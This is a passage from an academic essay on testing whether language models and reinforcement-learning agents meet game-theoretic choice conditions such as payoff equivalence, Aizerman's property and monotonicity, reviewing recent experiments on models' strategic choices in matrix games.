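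A limited order of rationality is often enough to predict choices in a particular finite game. In the three-by-three game, Row needs only third-order rationality to choose T. A model will therefore play as the theory predicts in that game if it and its opponents are reliably third-order rational.

A player can have common belief in rationality without working through the levels one at a time. A small type structure can describe an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, and one general argument can cover infinitely many steps. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, for example, if everyone expects the same positive number, each player should guess lower, so only 0 is stable. A model that uses this argument may have no particular depth of reasoning, and its choice of 0 would look the same as that of a model that counted many steps or remembered the answer. Unfamiliar ring games with far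 more than four players could help to rule out memory, but each game would still test only finitely many levels.

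## Whether learned agents' choices meet the conditions

If a choice rule has certain properties, iterated elimination and common belief that everyone follows the rule lead to the same strategies. We can test a learned agent for these properties without knowing how it reasons, by changing a game in a controlled way and comparing the agent's choices. No published experiment seems to have done this for Trost's four properties or for monotonicity as Apt and Zvesper define it. The evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments that had other aims or didn't use games.

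### The same payoffs in another form

Independence of payoff equivalent conditions seems to require an agent to ignore distinctions that don't affect payoffs. A simple test is to list one of the opponent's moves twice. Brandl and Brandt call two actions clones if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the others do. Suppose Row in the three-by-three game knows that Column will play L or C. T gives Row 3 against L and 0 against C, while B gives 0 against L and 3 against C. An agent that considers all listed moves equally likely is indifferent between T and B. If we list C twice under different names, this agent gives C a total probability of two thirds. B then has an expected payoff of 2 and T only 1, so the agent rejects T, although only the list has changed.

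Experiments on language models have varied the labels, the story or the order of the options. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), position, narrative and prompt format all affect models' strategic choices.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had six models play 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves and against simple programs. Each player got 4 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 6 and the other player 1. One variant kept these payoffs but took its labels from the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to cooperation. Another kept the original labels but used stag hunt payoffs, so each player got 6 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector got 4.

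New labels made little difference to the stronger models, but Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponents. When the payoffs changed, many models moved towards cooperation, though Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 were more cautious. Both tests are needed, because an agent that always picked the first move on the list would pass the relabelling test without using the payoffs.

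Georgousis and colleagues also tripled the stakes in rock-paper-scissors when rock meets paper. This makes paper more tempting, so in equilibrium players counter it by choosing scissors 60% of the time, and choose rock and paper 20% each. Many models still played all three about equally often. The models' low scores are less informative, since two copies of a model average about zero in this game however they play. Zhang and Sarkar cite the experiment as evidence that models keep playing the familiar strategy after the equilibrium changes. That claim fits rock-paper-scissors better than the prisoner's dilemma, where many models did adjust.

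Changes to a game's story are harder to interpret because a story without numbers doesn't fix the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 models realistic scenarios with the structure of well-known games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the story raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that were best for the players as a group by 10.6 points. When the prompt contained only payoffs, most models chose the equilibrium action in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that cooperates when the story has no numbers may have assumed that the characters care about each other, which would give the game different payoffs.

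It is better to state the payoffs every time and change only the words around them. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does this with a single prisoner's dilemma, described in standard, moral or risk-related language. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random games and randomly assigns the names Circle and Square to the two actions. Its prompt for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, however, states the Nash equilibrium, so a model can choose the equilibrium action without working it out.

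In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model zero-sum games with random payoffs and no names or stories, and asked for both players' equilibrium probabilities. An answer passed if the players' combined gain from switching to best responses was less than a fifth of the game's payoff range. In matching pennies, for instance, an answer can have one player choose heads almost 70% of the time and still pass if the other plays 50–50.

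The model did well on famous games, but with four attempts at each random game it solved only 34% of those with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Choosing the move with the best worst-case payoff for each player would have solved 72%, 74% and 28%. Nie and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the model had memorised the famous games. The comparison doesn't test payoff equivalence, because the payoffs changed along with the names.

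They ran a closer test on models they had trained to solve such games. Reordering the moves changed the score by an average of 0.02 to 0.05, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1 and the pass mark is 0.9. Adding a constant to the payoffs or rescaling them had a similar effect. The trained models therefore treated equivalent games almost alike, at least in the quality of their answers.

Order can matter much more when options are equally good. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios, labelled A and B. Most, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave nearly all the probability to one label. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but in a game it could make an agent seem to reject a strategy that is exactly as good as the one it chooses. In their other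 tests, they corrected for position by presenting the options in different orders.

### Removing options the agent has rejected

Aizerman's property requires that rejected options stay rejected when we remove other rejected options. To test it, we can offer an agent several options, remove some that it rejects, and check whether it now accepts another that it rejected before. Most experiments instead add an option to a pair, but the comparison is the same.

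*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the attraction effect. A person prefers y to x, but switches to x when we add a decoy that is clearly worse than x but not clearly worse than y. This violates Aizerman's property because the person rejects both y and the decoy when offered all three options, but accepts y once the decoy is removed.

Buchanan and Foster tested a related condition by asking twelve models to choose between portfolios described by expected return and risk. The models answered with one letter and no written reasoning. All twelve gave a higher probability to a portfolio that had a higher return and lower risk than the other. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster's index for this effect is 1 if the odds don't change. The models' averages ranged from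 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model (equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2) to 0.12 for Gemma 4 (a factor of about 15).

Constant odds are a stronger requirement than Aizerman's property. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1,000 to 1 when the decoy is present, and removing the decoy divides these odds by 15. The model still prefers x, by about 67 to 1. If the odds had started at 2 to 1, the model would now prefer y by 7.5 to 1. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable, and that the changing odds affected choices only when a model was close to indifferent.

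People use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" both for constant odds and for a condition on sets of choices. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) states the second version, also called Sen's α, which requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen after other options are removed. Aizerman's property does not include this requirement, so it allows an accepted option to become unacceptable when the menu shrinks.

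Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured how often an extra option changed the top choice of Jev, a commercial model. Jev reads a text and gives a probability to each option on a list, such as the possible reasons for a bank customer's message. They started with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third option. On the banking messages, the top choice changed in 5–6% of all cases, and in 14–16% of the cases where Jev had rated both original answers plausible. When the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, these figures rose to 15% and 31%.

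These figures probably overstate the violations of Aizerman's property, because Jev often gives slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and the added option may sometimes have become the top choice itself. Adding an option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and slightly improved the odds of the right one, so Jev didn't show an attraction effect.

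Agents can avoid menu effects by scoring each option separately. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option, the rest of the list made almost no difference, but Jev chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Some reinforcement-learning agents already score options separately. A simple Q-learner stores a value for each action, so if we stop its learning and remove an action it rejected, its highest-valued action stays the same. But if we retrain the agent without that action, its values may change.

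### Giving the opponent more moves

A monotonic rule never rejects a strategy merely because the opponent might do more things. We can test this by adding moves for the opponent and leaving the agent's own options and existing payoffs alone. Here are Row's payoffs from the three-by-three game without the column for R:

| | L | C |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 0 |
| **M** | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 |

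Suppose we first tell the agent that Column can play only L, and later that Column can play L or C. A rule that maximises expected utility accepts only T in the first case, and T and B in the second. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret also accepts only T in the first case, but it violates monotonicity by dropping T in the second, where it accepts only M, as it does in the full game.

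One choice in each case may not be enough to identify the agent's rule. If the agent plays T and then B, it may expect Column to play C, and T would still be acceptable under a different belief. The experimenter therefore has to control what the agent expects, for example by telling it in both cases that Column will certainly play L. An agent that maximises expected utility should then play T both times. If the agent instead abandons T when C becomes available, the mere availability of C seems to affect its choice, as it does for a regret minimiser.

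The closest experiment to this is by Nie and colleagues, who hid three-by-three games inside larger ones. To make a twelve-by-twelve game, they added nine moves for Row that were worse than Row's original moves. They also added nine for Column that were worse than Column's original moves as long as Row kept to the original three. Two rounds of elimination therefore lead back to the small game, and the equilibrium doesn't change.

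Models trained on worked solutions to small games solved 95% of these enlarged games, compared with about 1% of ordinary random games of the same size. A model trained by reinforcement learning solved 90%, and 76% when the games had twenty moves per player. The untrained model solved almost none. When the added moves had random payoffs instead, the trained models solved at most 6% of the twelve-by-twelve games.

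Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained models recognised dominated moves. They argue that a model that merely spotted the familiar small game would also have succeeded with random additions. But random additions usually change the equilibrium, so a model that solved the small game and ignored everything else would succeed with dominated additions and fail with random ones, as the trained models did. Shuffling the enlarged games would help rule out that the models were just relying on position. The experiment also added moves for both players at once, so it can't isolate the effect of giving the opponent more options.

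### When does a probability count as acceptance?

The conditions concern sets of acceptable strategies, but language models and many reinforcement-learning agents choose from a probability distribution. We can't count every strategy with positive probability as acceptable because, as Buchanan and Foster explain, the softmax formula that language models use gives every option some probability, so no strategy would ever be rejected. Their dominance test requires only that the better portfolio be more likely than the worse one, so a model that chose the worse portfolio 49% of the time would still get a perfect score.

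We could instead accept strategies whose probability exceeds a threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold. Suppose an agent considers all of Column's available moves equally likely, and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff. With the payoffs above, its choices are:

| Column's available moves | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 84% | 11% | 4% |
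| **L or C** | 38% | 23% | 38% |

With a threshold of 30%, the agent accepts T in the first case and both T and B in the second, as the expected-utility rule does. With a threshold of 10%, it also accepts M in both cases, even though M is strictly dominated. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts T in the first case and nothing in the second, so it violates monotonicity.

Whether a strategy passes a threshold also depends on the model's temperature setting, which controls how random its choices are. In this example, halving the temperature lowers M's probability in the second case from 23% to 16%, so M would pass a 20% threshold before the change but not after.

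A threshold can also cause violations of Aizerman's property. Suppose an agent chooses four strategies with probabilities of 50%, 18%, 17% and 15%, and we accept those with at least 20%. Only the first is acceptable. If we remove the last two and the odds between the others stay the same, the second strategy's probability rises to 26%, so it becomes acceptable. We can avoid this by accepting strategies that are, say, at least half as likely as the most likely one, but this cut-off is also arbitrary. When Column can play L or C, M is acceptable with a cut-off of one half but not with one of four fifths.

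An agent can give a strategy a low probability without considering it worse than the others. In rock-paper-scissors with the stakes tripled when rock meets paper, an equilibrium player chooses rock and paper only 20% of the time each, although both do as well as scissors against another equilibrium player. A threshold of 25% would count rock and paper as rejected. Experimenters should therefore choose a range of thresholds in advance and check whether their conclusions hold across it.

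### Familiar games and new ones

A choice rule applies to every game in its domain, but an agent learns from a limited selection of games, so it may meet the conditions in those games and violate them in others. Nie and colleagues trained their main models only on games with two or three moves per player. With four attempts per game, the models that had learned from worked solutions solved 97% of new three-by-three games, 61% of five-by-five, 32% of seven-by-seven and almost none of the twelve-by-twelve games.

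Reinforcement learning gave less predictable results. It trained models without example solutions and rewarded them according to how close their answers were to equilibrium. The models from three training runs that differed only in random seed solved 58%, 40% and 14% of five-by-five games. A test of one trained agent may therefore reveal little about the method that produced it.

Nie and colleagues also drew payoffs from a bell curve instead of from whole numbers. In an initial test on eight-by-eight games, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 83%, and one trained on solutions solved 50%. With more games and more training runs, reinforcement learning averaged 36% and training on solutions averaged 49%. The choice of test games can also make results misleading. On twenty-by-twenty games of this kind, playing every move equally often always succeeded, so a model could pass without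 using the payoffs.

Sometimes an agent's answer doesn't specify a choice, so we can't say whether the agent violates monotonicity. Models that Nie and colleagues trained on games with three to five moves did better on seven-by-seven games, but they never produced a valid list of probabilities for a twelve-by-twelve game.

Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, argue that results on a fixed set of well-known games don't generalise reliably to the varied situations in which people use these models, so they generate new games instead. *GIFT* (2026) applies a similar idea to training by randomly transforming the payoffs and varying the wording of the prompt while preserving each game's strategic structure. This should encourage a model to treat equivalent games alike, but the model may still respond to differences that the training didn't vary.

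Many of these experiments used small or older models, or didn't let the models reason before answering, so their failure rates may not apply to the strongest current systems. The tests would be practical for any system in a small game, because Apt and Zvesper's theorem requires monotonicity only for sets of moves within the game being studied. In the three-by-three game, each player's opponent has seven non-empty sets of moves, which makes fourteen cases in total. An experimenter could test them all, repeating each one with different beliefs and thresholds.
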